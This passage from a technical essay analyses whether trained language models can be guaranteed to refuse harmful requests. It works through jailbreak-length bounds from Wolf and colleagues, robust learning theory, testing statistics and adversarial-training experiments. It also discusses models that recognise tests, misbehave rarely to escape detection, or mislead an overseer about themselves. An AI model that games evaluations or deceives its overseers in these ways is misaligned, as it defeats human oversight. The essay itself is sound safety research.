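All of this leaves open whether a well-trained model has a floor. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that models of a certain kind cannot have one. Their framework, *Behavior Expectation Bounds*, gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour. The model's score after a prompt is the expected score of its next sentence. If a sentence scores −1 when it carries out the forbidden act and +1 otherwise, a model that refuses with probability r scores 2r − 1.

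They then treat the model as a mixture of two generators of text:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

A language model can be described as a mixture of P₋, which behaves badly, and P₊, which behaves well, where α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The idea is that the model learns from many kinds of writing, some hostile and some polite, and adjusts to whichever kind the prompt resembles. Safety training may make α tiny without making it zero.

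The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero.
- P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt, with a score of at most γ, where γ is a negative number.
- P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊. When P₋ writes a text, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of the ratio is greater than β on average.

Given these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the model's score is below γ + ε. The length of this prompt, in sentences, is

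$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

After such a prompt, the model refuses with probability below (1 + γ + ε)/2. If P₋ always carries out the forbidden act, γ is −1 and an attacker can push the refusal probability as close to zero as they like. If γ is −0.5, the theorem rules out any floor above 0.25 but not a lower one.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. After the model reads a prompt s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are

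$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

The attacker builds s out of sentences that P₋ would write. On average, each sentence adds more than β to the logarithm of the second fraction, so at least one text of n sentences adds more than βn. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, however small α is. Once P₋ has nearly all the weight, the model continues the text almost exactly as P₋ would, and P₋ behaves badly after every prompt.

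Prompts that work can be common among hostile texts. Wolf and colleagues add an assumption that limits how much the evidence varies from text to text, and show that most texts sampled from P₋ then succeed if they are long enough. This guarantee requires texts at least twice as long as the main theorem does.

### How many hostile sentences would it take?

A simplified version of the calculation treats every hostile sentence as equally strong evidence. Suppose each one multiplies the odds of P₋ by e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. P₋ has 99% of the weight when its odds reach 99, which takes

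$$n = 2\left(\ln 99 + \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)$$

sentences. For α = 10⁻⁶ this comes to 36.8, so the attacker needs 37 sentences. For α = 10⁻⁹ it comes to 50.6, so the attacker needs 51. The weight of P₋ changes with the length of the prompt as follows:

| Hostile sentences | Weight of P₋ if α = 10⁻⁶ | Weight of P₋ if α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
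| 20 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| 30 | 77% | 0.33% |
| 37 | 99.1% | 9.8% |
| 51 | over 99.99% | 99.2% |

Making the bad component a thousand times less likely forces the attacker to add only 14 more sentences. Behaviour also changes abruptly as prompts get longer. A developer who tested the α = 10⁻⁶ model on prompts of up to ten hostile sentences would see almost no failures, yet forty-sentence prompts would nearly always succeed if P₋ always carries out the forbidden act.

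The theorem's formula gives slightly larger numbers. With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, it requires 40 sentences for α = 10⁻⁶ and 54 for α = 10⁻⁹. Most of the difference comes from the ln 4 term, which the proof uses to turn a bound on the odds into a bound on the score. Under the assumptions, some prompt of the required length is certain to work, but shorter prompts may work too.

Some common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't change the conclusion. If a system generates k replies and returns the best behaved, the theorem's prompt grows by (ln k)/β sentences, which is about nine sentences for 100 replies when β = 0.5. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour also makes the attacker write more, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals count as evidence for P₊, which the attacker has to outweigh. The results on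 system prompts and conversations need further assumptions about how similar P₋ and P₊ are.

Safety training could even help the attacker if it raises β while lowering α. If it reduces α from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ but doubles β from 0.5 to 1, the number of hostile sentences needed in the simplified calculation falls from 37 to 26. Wolf and colleagues found a hint of this in one model, where their estimate of β was about five times larger after safety training with human feedback, but they leave the general claim as a conjecture.

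### Do real models have a separable bad component?

Anyone can write a model's distribution as a mixture of two others, but the theorem has a stronger requirement. One component must have a fixed positive weight and behave badly after any prompt, even one full of polite refusals.

Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a real model, so they used substitutes. For P₊ they took Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from 2023, and for P₋ they fine-tuned a copy of it to behave badly. For a behaviour called agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20, forty times the value in the worked example. Texts written by the badly behaved copy made the original model behave badly within a few sentences, and a system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

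The experiment is good evidence that a few hostile sentences can change a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model is a mixture of the required kind, because a model with a general tendency to continue in the style of its prompt would respond similarly. The experiments also concerned attitudes (agreeableness and opposition to immigration), and a model may respond differently when the hostile text leads up to a specific forbidden act, such as stealing a user's files.

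An agent could have no component that behaves badly after every prompt. Suppose that, whatever text came before, the agent's next sentence carries out the forbidden act with probability 0.01 and otherwise does something legitimate. This agent has a floor of 0.99 against prompts of any length, and it writes n forbidden sentences in a row with probability 0.01ⁿ. A component that behaves badly after every prompt would always have a negative score, which means that it carries out the act more than half the time. It would therefore write n forbidden sentences in a row with probability greater than 0.5ⁿ, so its weight in the agent could be at most 0.02ⁿ. This must hold for every n, so the weight is zero and the theorem does not apply.

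The example shows how adversarial training could avoid the theorem's conclusion, though whether training can produce such an agent is a separate question. The training would have to stop hostile text from accumulating as evidence for bad behaviour, or leave no component that behaves badly after every prompt. Weakening the evidence may not be enough. Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that a version of the result still holds when the evidence per sentence shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows, provided it shrinks no faster than a power law. In that version, the relationship between α and prompt length is different.

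The theorem also assumes that the attacker can write a prompt as long as the formula requires, but a real model has a finite context window. In the worked example, ten hostile sentences raise the weight of P₋ to only 0.015%. If no sentence could multiply the odds by more than e⁰·⁵, and P₊ always refused, the model would have a floor above 0.999 against prompts of ten sentences. Wolf and colleagues accept that limits on length could serve as a guardrail in theory. To rely on such a limit, a developer would need to know the most evidence that any sentence can provide, whereas the theorem assumes only a lower limit on the average. The context would also have to be short, because keeping P₋ below 1% after 1,000 hostile sentences in this example would require an α of about 10⁻²¹⁹.

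### Has nobody shown a floor, or does none exist?

If S contains unchecked inputs and the training examples are the only evidence, then nobody has shown that a floor exists. Concluding that there is no floor would require further premises. The argument from the sound and flawed models doesn't support that conclusion, because the sound model has a floor. An incomplete search or a low average loss also leaves open the possibility of a failure, but doesn't prove that one exists.

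A critic who concludes that no floor of p exists needs a reason to think that the refusal probability falls below p somewhere in S. One such reason is an input in S on which the model fails often enough. Another is that the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues hold for the model and S includes prompts of the required length.

The way language models sample text also rules out a floor, but only a floor of exactly 1. At each step, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ and picks it with probability

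$$\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An exponential is always positive, so every token has some chance of appearing, and so does every text short enough for the model to write, including one that carries out the forbidden act. But that chance can be tiny. If the text is 50 tokens long and each token has a probability of one in a million, the model writes it once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Other texts could carry out the same act, but nothing in the formula forces the combined probability above 1%, so a floor of 0.99 remains possible. Some systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, or use separate software to block certain tool calls, which can make the probability of the act exactly zero.

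Wolf and colleagues state in their abstract that if a model has a finite probability of showing some behaviour, there are prompts that can trigger it. They limit this statement to their framework, whose assumptions require more than a positive probability. So although sampling gives every behaviour a positive probability, the result does not show that all language models lack floors against all behaviours. For example, if an agent carries out a forbidden act 1% of the time regardless of the prompt, the act always has a positive probability, but no prompt makes it more likely.

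## Under what assumptions can training data bound failures on new inputs?

Training examples can establish a floor if the developer knows how a model's behaviour on one input limits its behaviour on others. Suppose every input is a point in space, and the failure probability f changes by at most 1 per unit of distance:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Suppose also that f is at most 0.01 at every training point, and that every possible input lies within 0.05 of a training point. If t is the training point nearest to a new input x, then

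$$f(x) \le f(t) + \lVert x - t \rVert \le 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06$$

The model therefore refuses with probability at least 0.94 on every input, including untested ones. The assumption about distance rules out the flawed model that behaves well on every training input but always complies on one other input, because its failure probability would have to rise from 0.01 to 1 over a distance of 0.05.

A set of points that comes this close to every input is called a *cover*, and the number of points it needs grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. If the inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, each training point covers a small cube with sides of 0.1. Ten points are enough in one dimension and 100 in two, but ten dimensions require 10¹⁰. No arrangement needs fewer, because the small cubes have to fill the large one. If f could change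 by 100 per unit of distance, the same bound of 0.06 would require a training point within 0.0005 of every input, or 10³⁰ points in ten dimensions.

### Can a developer check these assumptions for text?

For text, the developer first has to choose how to measure distance. One option is to count the tokens that differ between two texts of the same length. Since f is a probability, it cannot change by more than 1 per token, so the first assumption always holds. But two different texts are at least one token apart, so having a training point within 0.05 of every input would require every text to be in the training data.

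A bound would be useful at larger distances only if f changed by much less than 1 per token, and successful jailbreaks show that f can change quickly. If replacing ten tokens raises the failure probability from 0 to 0.9, at least one of those replacements raises it by 0.09 or more. Even coming within one token of every ten-token string would take more than 10³⁹ training strings, assuming a vocabulary of 32,000.

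Embeddings allow smaller distances. A developer can calculate an upper limit on how fast a network's output changes by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues, 2017) derives limits of this kind and warns that they can be far too loose for deep networks. If each of 32 layers can at most double a change, the limit is a factor of about four billion, even if no real input comes close to it. Covering embeddings is also infeasible, because with 1,000 dimensions the cube in the example would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points for a single token.

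A distance based on meaning would put a request and its translation close together, so a cover might need far fewer points. But Addepalli and colleagues warned that an attacker could construct sentences with different meanings that their measure places close together, and f could change sharply between those sentences. None of these distances gives a developer both a believable limit on how fast f changes and a cover of feasible size.

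### Robust PAC learning

Learning theory needs no cover because it bounds an average. It assumes that the training examples and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution D. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a learner must, with high probability over the draw of its examples, produce a predictor nearly as good as the best one in some class.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, add an attacker who can replace each input x with anything in its set of allowed changes A(x). Their predictors choose between two labels, which could stand for "refuse" and "comply". A class H is robustly learnable if, for every ε and δ, some finite number of examples is enough for the learner's predictor h to satisfy

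$$R(h) \le \inf_{h' \in H} R(h') + \varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution D. Here R is the robust risk, the average over D of the worst case within A(x). The guarantee is relative to the class, so if the best predictor in H has a robust risk of 0.3, the learner may end up with 0.3 + ε.

Without an attacker, whether training data can bound failures on new inputs depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of predictors the learner considers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If it is finite, the learner can pick the predictor with the fewest training errors. Montasser and colleagues show that this approach can fail when there is an attacker. They construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 in which no learner restricted to picking a member of the class can succeed. For any such learner and any number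 of examples, there is a distribution on which some member has zero robust risk (the probability that an attacker can cause an error on a new input), but the learner's choice has a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The proof uses a class of predictors with hidden errors close to ordinary inputs. The training examples can show which predictors are safe near the inputs already drawn, but those predictors may still have errors near the remaining inputs. Like the learners that fail in the proof, adversarial training must choose a predictor from a fixed class, since it searches one family of networks for the weights with the lowest worst-case training loss. The theorem shows that a finite VC dimension and a perfect robust score on the training set do not guarantee robustness on new inputs. Because the class in the proof is artificial, the theorem does not show that adversarial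 training fails on language models.

A learner that can go outside the class always succeeds if the VC dimension is finite. The one in the proof trains many predictors on small subsets of the examples and takes a majority vote. It chooses the subsets so that at least five-ninths of the predictors are correct on every allowed change to every training example. The vote depends on relatively few examples, which limits how much it can overfit. When the class contains a predictor with zero robust risk, the number of examples needed is at most

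$$2^{O(v)}\,\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where v is the VC dimension and O hides constants.

If the attacker has at most k possible changes to each input, another version of the bound grows only roughly in proportion to log k. This is encouraging for text, because there are about 10⁴⁵ ten-token suffixes but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 104, so allowing all of them need not require a vast number of examples. But the learner must find predictors that are correct on every allowed change to the training examples, and a limited search for suffixes cannot confirm that they are. The bound also grows with the VC dimension, which for neural networks generally increases with the number of weights, and language models have billions of weights.

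The robust risk would cover every input if the attacker could turn any input into any other. In this case, which Montasser and colleagues consider, the best predictor gives every input the same label, and the learner needs only one example to choose that label. For a chatbot, this means refusing everything or nothing.

### How many examples does robustness require?

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how much more data robustness requires for one simple distribution. Each input has d coordinates and belongs to one of two classes. The classes are centred at θ and −θ, whose coordinates are about 1 in size. Each example is its class's centre plus random noise, which can be as large as a constant times d^¼ in each coordinate.

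A single example is enough to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1%, because weak evidence from many coordinates adds up. But suppose an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε. The number of examples the learner needs is then at least of the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

and about ε²√d examples are sufficient. With fewer than the lower limit, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Apart from the logarithm, a hundredfold increase in the number of coordinates requires ten times as many examples.

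With one example, the learner's estimate of θ is mostly noise. On ordinary inputs the errors in different coordinates tend to cancel, but an attacker can shift each coordinate of the input so that its error counts against the correct answer. Averaging n examples reduces the noise by a factor of √n, which weakens the attack once n is large enough.

These results concern average error for one distribution and one type of change, and meeting the lower limit is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. Schmidt and colleagues also show that the number of examples needed depends on the data. When every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any small shift. Text is also made of discrete units, so a system that accepts only real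 tokens is already immune to small shifts in their embeddings. But attackers of language models replace or add whole tokens, which rounding cannot undo.

Their experiments on photographs show that a model trained on too few examples can withstand attacks on those examples but often fail under attack on new ones. After adversarial training on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images, a network fitted its training images even under attack. On new images, it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and 47% with one. Hu and colleagues cite this need for extra data as one reason adversarially trained language models still fail on ordinary rewordings.

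Some of the additional data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust risk into ordinary accuracy and stability, meaning whether the answer stays the same under the allowed changes. Measuring stability requires no labels, so unlabelled examples can help reduce the risk from instability. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that in similar simple models, additional examples can widen the gap in test error between robust and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it.

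### A bound for nearby distributions

All of these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Sinha and colleagues relax this assumption with a version of adversarial training that has a bound on average loss for every distribution sufficiently close to the training distribution.

They measure closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest total movement of probability between inputs that turns one distribution into another. In their experiments, they calculate movement as the amount of probability moved times the square of the distance it travels. With a limit of ρ = 0.01, an attacker could move every input by 0.1, or move 1% of inputs by 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

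For each training example xᵢ, the method searches for a change that raises the loss L by more than it costs:

$$\phi_\gamma(x_i) = \sup_{x'}\big\{L(x') - \gamma\lVert x' - x_i\rVert^2\big\}$$

The penalty γ sets the price of distance. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the changed input, and repeats. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the search has a single peak, and following the gradient reliably finds it. With high probability over the draw of n training examples, every distribution P within the budget ρ satisfies

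$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[L(x)] \le \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(x_i) + \epsilon_n$$

where εₙ allows for the finite number of examples. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is never lower than the failure probability. If γ = 2, ρ = 0.01, the average of φ is 0.03 and εₙ = 0.02, then average failure is at most 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.07 under any distribution within the budget.

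This bound covers more than the training distribution, because the nearby distributions can include inputs that D never produces. But it only limits the average loss, so the model could still fail every time on the 1% of inputs that the attacker moved furthest. To cover an attacker who always submits the worst input, ρ would have to be at least the average squared distance from ordinary inputs to that one. If that average is 1 and γ is 2, the bound exceeds 2, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Lowering γ to zero removes the γρ term, but φ then becomes the worst loss over all inputs, which is what the developer was trying to bound.

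In tests on artificial two-dimensional data and handwritten digits, the bound stayed above the estimated worst average loss on new data and nearly matched it around the level of robustness reached in training. But the plotted bounds left out εₙ, which scales with √(d/n) for a model with d adjustable weights. For eight billion weights and the 1,600 prompts that Hu and colleagues generated, √(d/n) is about 2,200. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. They also give a bound without εₙ for a fixed set of test examples, but it covers only changes to those examples.

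This approach is also harder to apply to language models. A translated request may be far from the original in embedding space, so a small ρ would not cover a switch to translated requests. The method's efficiency also depends on a smooth network and a large penalty, and a large penalty protects only against small changes. Sinha and colleagues prove that for networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose output has a sharp corner, finding the worst change within fixed limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time.

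### Theory for language models

Some recent theory uses simplified versions of language models. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how the length of the suffixes used in training affects protection against longer ones. They proved an upper bound on error under attack that depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

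where M is the number of altered items in the input during testing or training. Doubling the training length therefore offsets a fourfold increase in the attack's length. In experiments on five real models, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

The theorem concerns a simplified network like the one Fu and Wang studied. It bounds the network's squared error, averaged over random regression problems, under the worst allowed changes to the suffix. Fu and Wang bound the same kind of average. Although their training alters embeddings, the attack in their bound alters the inputs. Neither theorem gives a failure rate for a real language model.

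A *PAC-Bayesian* bound can apply to much larger models because it replaces the VC dimension with a measure of how much training changed the model. The developer chooses a probability distribution Q₀ over possible models before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. The average loss of a model drawn from Q then exceeds its average training loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

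with probability at least 1 − δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if training changed nothing and grows as Q concentrates on models that were improbable under Q₀. If KL is 1,000, n is one million and δ is 0.05, the difference is at most about 0.022.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) use this bound to analyse pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Their loss is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of the model's answers and real-world answers, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of answers under the two distributions. They estimate that the bound is below 1 for realistic models, based on an assumption about how often different prompts occur.

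A low value of this loss does not show that a model will refuse harmful requests. Su and colleagues define a harmful topic as one on which the world's answers are mostly harmful, so a model that imitates the world well will give mostly harmful answers. The bound is also weaker for prompts on harmful topics, because the overall bound must be divided by their share of all prompts. If the overall bound is 0.03 and 10% of prompts concern harmful topics, the bound for those prompts is 0.3. If only 1% do, it is 3, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 1.

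The same kind of inequality could bound average failure on harmful prompts if the developer used f as the loss. For 1,600 independent prompts and δ = 0.05, it would limit the difference to 0.1 only if KL were at most 29 (about 42 bits of information). That is very little for a process that adjusts billions of weights. Adversarial training also selects prompts that made the model fail, so they are not independent draws from the distribution of future requests.

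Su and colleagues argue that safety training cannot prevent jailbreaks. They assume, among other things, that the model can still produce harmful answers after safety training. That assumption alone does not imply a high failure rate, because a possible answer can be extremely improbable.

### A surrogate for the distribution of harmful prompts

Hu and colleagues give a theorem for the method that trains on prompts from a diffusion model. The diffusion model is a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the unknown distribution of prompts that come before harmful answers in real language. Let R_pop be the robust risk under the real distribution and R_diff the robust risk under the surrogate. If the loss always lies between −M and M, and the surrogate's error is at most ε, then

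$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

The error is the total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for a given harmful answer, averaged over harmful answers. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.10, so a risk of 0.02 on generated prompts would mean at most 0.12 on real ones. If the loss is a failure probability, it lies between 0 and 1, which is half the range that M = 1 allows, so the difference is at most 0.05.

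The proof compares the two risks for one harmful answer at a time. The real and generated prompts may have different distributions, but the loss on any given prompt is the same under both. The two average losses therefore differ by at most 2M times the total variation distance between the two distributions. Averaging this bound over harmful answers gives the result.

The main text defines R_pop over all language, but the assumption about the surrogate covers only harmful answers. The theorem therefore does not follow, because a surrogate that is accurate for harmful answers could be wrong about the prompts for other answers. The appendix defines R_pop over harmful answers only. The proof works with that definition, which is also the relevant one for refusal.

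The more serious problem is that nobody knows ε. Hu and colleagues do not estimate it, and doing so would require knowing how probable each prompt is in real language. A developer could train a classifier to distinguish real prompts from generated ones, but its accuracy would only give a lower bound on ε. If the classifier were right 75% of the time on an equal mixture, ε would be at least 0.5, and with M = 1 the theorem would allow a difference of 1 or more. A classifier that did no better than chance would not show that ε is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

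The training procedure also differs from the one in the theorem:

- Hu and colleagues kept only the 16 most effective of every 1,000 generated prompts. The total variation distance between such a selection and the full distribution is about 0.98, so a small ε for the surrogate says little about the prompts used in training.
- The theorem needs a bounded loss, but the training loss contains logarithms of probabilities and has no fixed limit. The paper suggests cutting the loss off at M, which would satisfy the assumption.
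- R_diff uses the worst change to each prompt's embeddings. The experiments placed practically no limit on the size of these changes and searched for them in 20 or 40 steps. The search may have missed much worse changes, in which case the measured training loss understates R_diff.

Better estimates of all these quantities would still bound only an average. An attacker can choose a prompt that is very rare in real language, and the model could fail on it every time without contradicting the theorem.

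### Searching over descriptions of inputs

Relaxed adversarial training, Christiano's proposal to let the adversary describe a bad input without producing it, could in principle reach inputs that no sample contains. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger turned it into a training penalty. The adversary proposes a description, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had published. An overseer then estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

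$$P(\text{input fits the description}) \times P(\text{model misbehaves} \mid \text{input fits the description})$$

The adversary looks for a description that maximises the probability that an input fits it times the probability that the model misbehaves on such an input, and training penalises the model according to the highest product found. If one input in a million contains the factors and the model always misbehaves when it sees them, the product is only 0.000001. This penalty makes sense if the aim is to limit the average rate of misbehaviour in deployment. To guarantee a refusal floor of p, the developer would have to ignore how rare the inputs are and show that the model misbehaves with probability at most 1 − p on inputs fitting any description, even one that fits only a single input.

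The overseer cannot estimate the second probability in the RSA example by running the model, because nobody can write the input. It has to predict the model's behaviour from what is inside it. Hubinger identified four things that would have to be true for the method to work:

- When the overseer concludes that the probability of misbehaviour is below some limit, it really is.
- If the probability is above the limit, some description exists that would convince the overseer of this.
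- The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find a model that the overseer can confidently judge to be safe.

Hubinger thought the last condition was the most critical, because the model would have to be both capable and transparent enough for an overseer to verify. His proposal also risks circularity because the overseer is an enhanced version of the model it oversees, so a model that has already gone wrong could give misleading answers about itself. He suggested using an earlier, trusted version as the overseer, which would work only if the model could not learn to deceive that version between checks.

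Hubinger also considered a weaker guarantee, which treats each deployment step as another independent draw from the training distribution. Suppose the model has behaved acceptably in m training steps, and that before training every possible rate of acceptable behaviour was equally likely. The probability of at least one unacceptable act in n deployment steps is then

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million acceptable training steps, the estimated chance of at least one unacceptable step is about 1% over 10,000 deployment steps and 50% over a million. The calculation works only if deployment resembles training. It fails if the model can tell the two apart and behaves differently in deployment, so Hubinger thought even this guarantee would require some way of looking inside the model. It also fails if an attacker chooses the inputs.

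## What can testing show about how often a model fails?

A developer can also run the finished model and count its failures. This needs no theory of how the model learned, and the result doesn't depend on how many weights it has. Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from some distribution, samples one reply to each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any q that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest remaining value is

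$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.0003, or 300 failures per million similar requests. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra tests, since going from 95% to 99.9% only changes the bound from 3/n to 6.9/n, where n is the number of tests. The 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

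The bound applies only to the average failure rate across requests. A model that passes ten thousand tests without a failure may still fail every time on a topic that makes up 0.02% of requests.

Repeating a single prompt gives a lower bound on the refusal rate, but only for that prompt. If the model refuses 3,000 times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it has at least a 99.9% chance of refusing that prompt. For a list of 1,000 prompts, 3,000 replies to each would not be enough, because some of the 1,000 bounds would probably be wrong by chance. To be 95% confident in all the bounds together, the tester needs about 9,900 refusals in a row on every prompt, or 9.9 million replies in total.

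### Repeated attempts

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success rises from 63% in 1,000 independent attempts to 95% in 3,000. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 1% in 1,000 attempts, the chance per attempt would have to be about 0.001%. Showing that for one prompt would take about 300,000 refusals in a row.

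A model that fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt has the same average failure rate as one that always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. But if someone picks a prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times, the first model has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while the second has a 0.1% chance. A test that samples only one reply per prompt can't distinguish the two models, however many prompts it uses, because that requires sampling the same prompts repeatedly.

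Published attack success rates often don't show this kind of variation. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that an attack may have a high success rate yet fail to reproduce consistently.

### When does the 3/n bound apply?

The calculation assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the inputs. Suppose one kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 tests, and an attacker sends nothing else. If the model passes 10,000 tests, probably only about one of them used that kind of request, so the tester has learned almost nothing about how often the model will fail against this attacker.

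Testers can add attacks to the test set, but the bound then covers only the set of attacks they sampled from. Even changing an attack's settings can expose new failures. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, within each of two families of attack, the most successful settings missed some vulnerable prompts that other settings exposed. A defender who fixed every failure found with the most successful settings would still be open to the same attack with other settings.

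The test cases also have to be independent. If a tester makes 10,000 prompts by putting 100 harmful requests into each of 100 templates, and the model's failures depend only on the template, the test contains only 100 independent cases. The bound is then 3%, a hundred times the 0.03% that 10,000 independent cases would give.

Finally, a person or an automated judge must recognise the failures. If an automated judge catches only 60% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe replies would also produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 tests where the model never fails. A person would have to check each one, and how they classify borderline cases could decide the result.

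### Models that can recognise a test

A model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Let d be the probability that it recognises a test, and suppose it always behaves safely when it does. If it fails at rate f otherwise, the failure rate in testing is (1 − d)f, and n clean tests establish only

$$f \le \frac{3}{n(1-d)}$$

Let f be the model's failure rate when it doesn't think it is being tested. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on f is 0.3% if the model recognises 90% of them as tests, and 3% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. The failure rate in real use would be f, provided the model never mistook real use for a test.

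The tester doesn't know d. Asking the model to sort transcripts into tests and real use can show that it is able to tell them apart. But a poor score would not prove that it can't, because the model may use cues it doesn't report or answer badly on purpose.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* considers both this possibility and another that doesn't require the system to tell tests from deployment. A system with goals its developers didn't intend could misbehave at random, so rarely that training and testing would probably miss it. If it misbehaved once per million actions on average, there would be a 99% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests, but ten million actions in deployment would include about ten. The 3/n bound would still be correct, though too loose to reveal the problem. It can be wrong if the system waits for signs of real deployment before misbehaving.

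### The injury filter

Ziegler and his colleagues' 2022 experiment shows how much the results of a random test and a deliberate search can differ. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A separate classifier estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced or worsened an injury. The system rejected any sentence with an estimated chance above about 0.2% and kept sampling until one passed. This filter rejected more than half of the generated sentences, but human raters liked those that passed almost as much as unfiltered ones.

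The team then trained the classifier on about 19,000 adversarial examples. Contractors wrote some from scratch, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to make many more. For the rest, contractors rewrote violent passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

To measure failures on ordinary stories, contractors labelled 100,033 passages, of which about 2.4% contained a new injury. The estimated failure rates after filtering were:

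| Classifier | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| After all three kinds of adversarial training | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

Almost all of the improvement from 2.4% therefore came from filtering with a strict threshold. The test could not detect a further benefit from adversarial training, because each classifier missed only two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. Both of the final classifier's misses were debatable. In one, a character remarks that another "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean he had been injured, ill or drunk. The team thought the intervals probably understated the uncertainty, since a few missed passages could have raised the estimates substantially.

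Adversarial training did make deliberate attacks slower. According to the published version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, the average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The team also estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier through random testing would require labelling about 30,000 examples, at a cost of about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

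The comparison makes the system look somewhat worse than it is, because contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves. This let them attack the classifier alone, often with sentences the story generator was unlikely to produce. Even so, the failure rate of about 3 in 100,000 on random stories was a poor guide to how the classifier would perform against someone trying to fool it.

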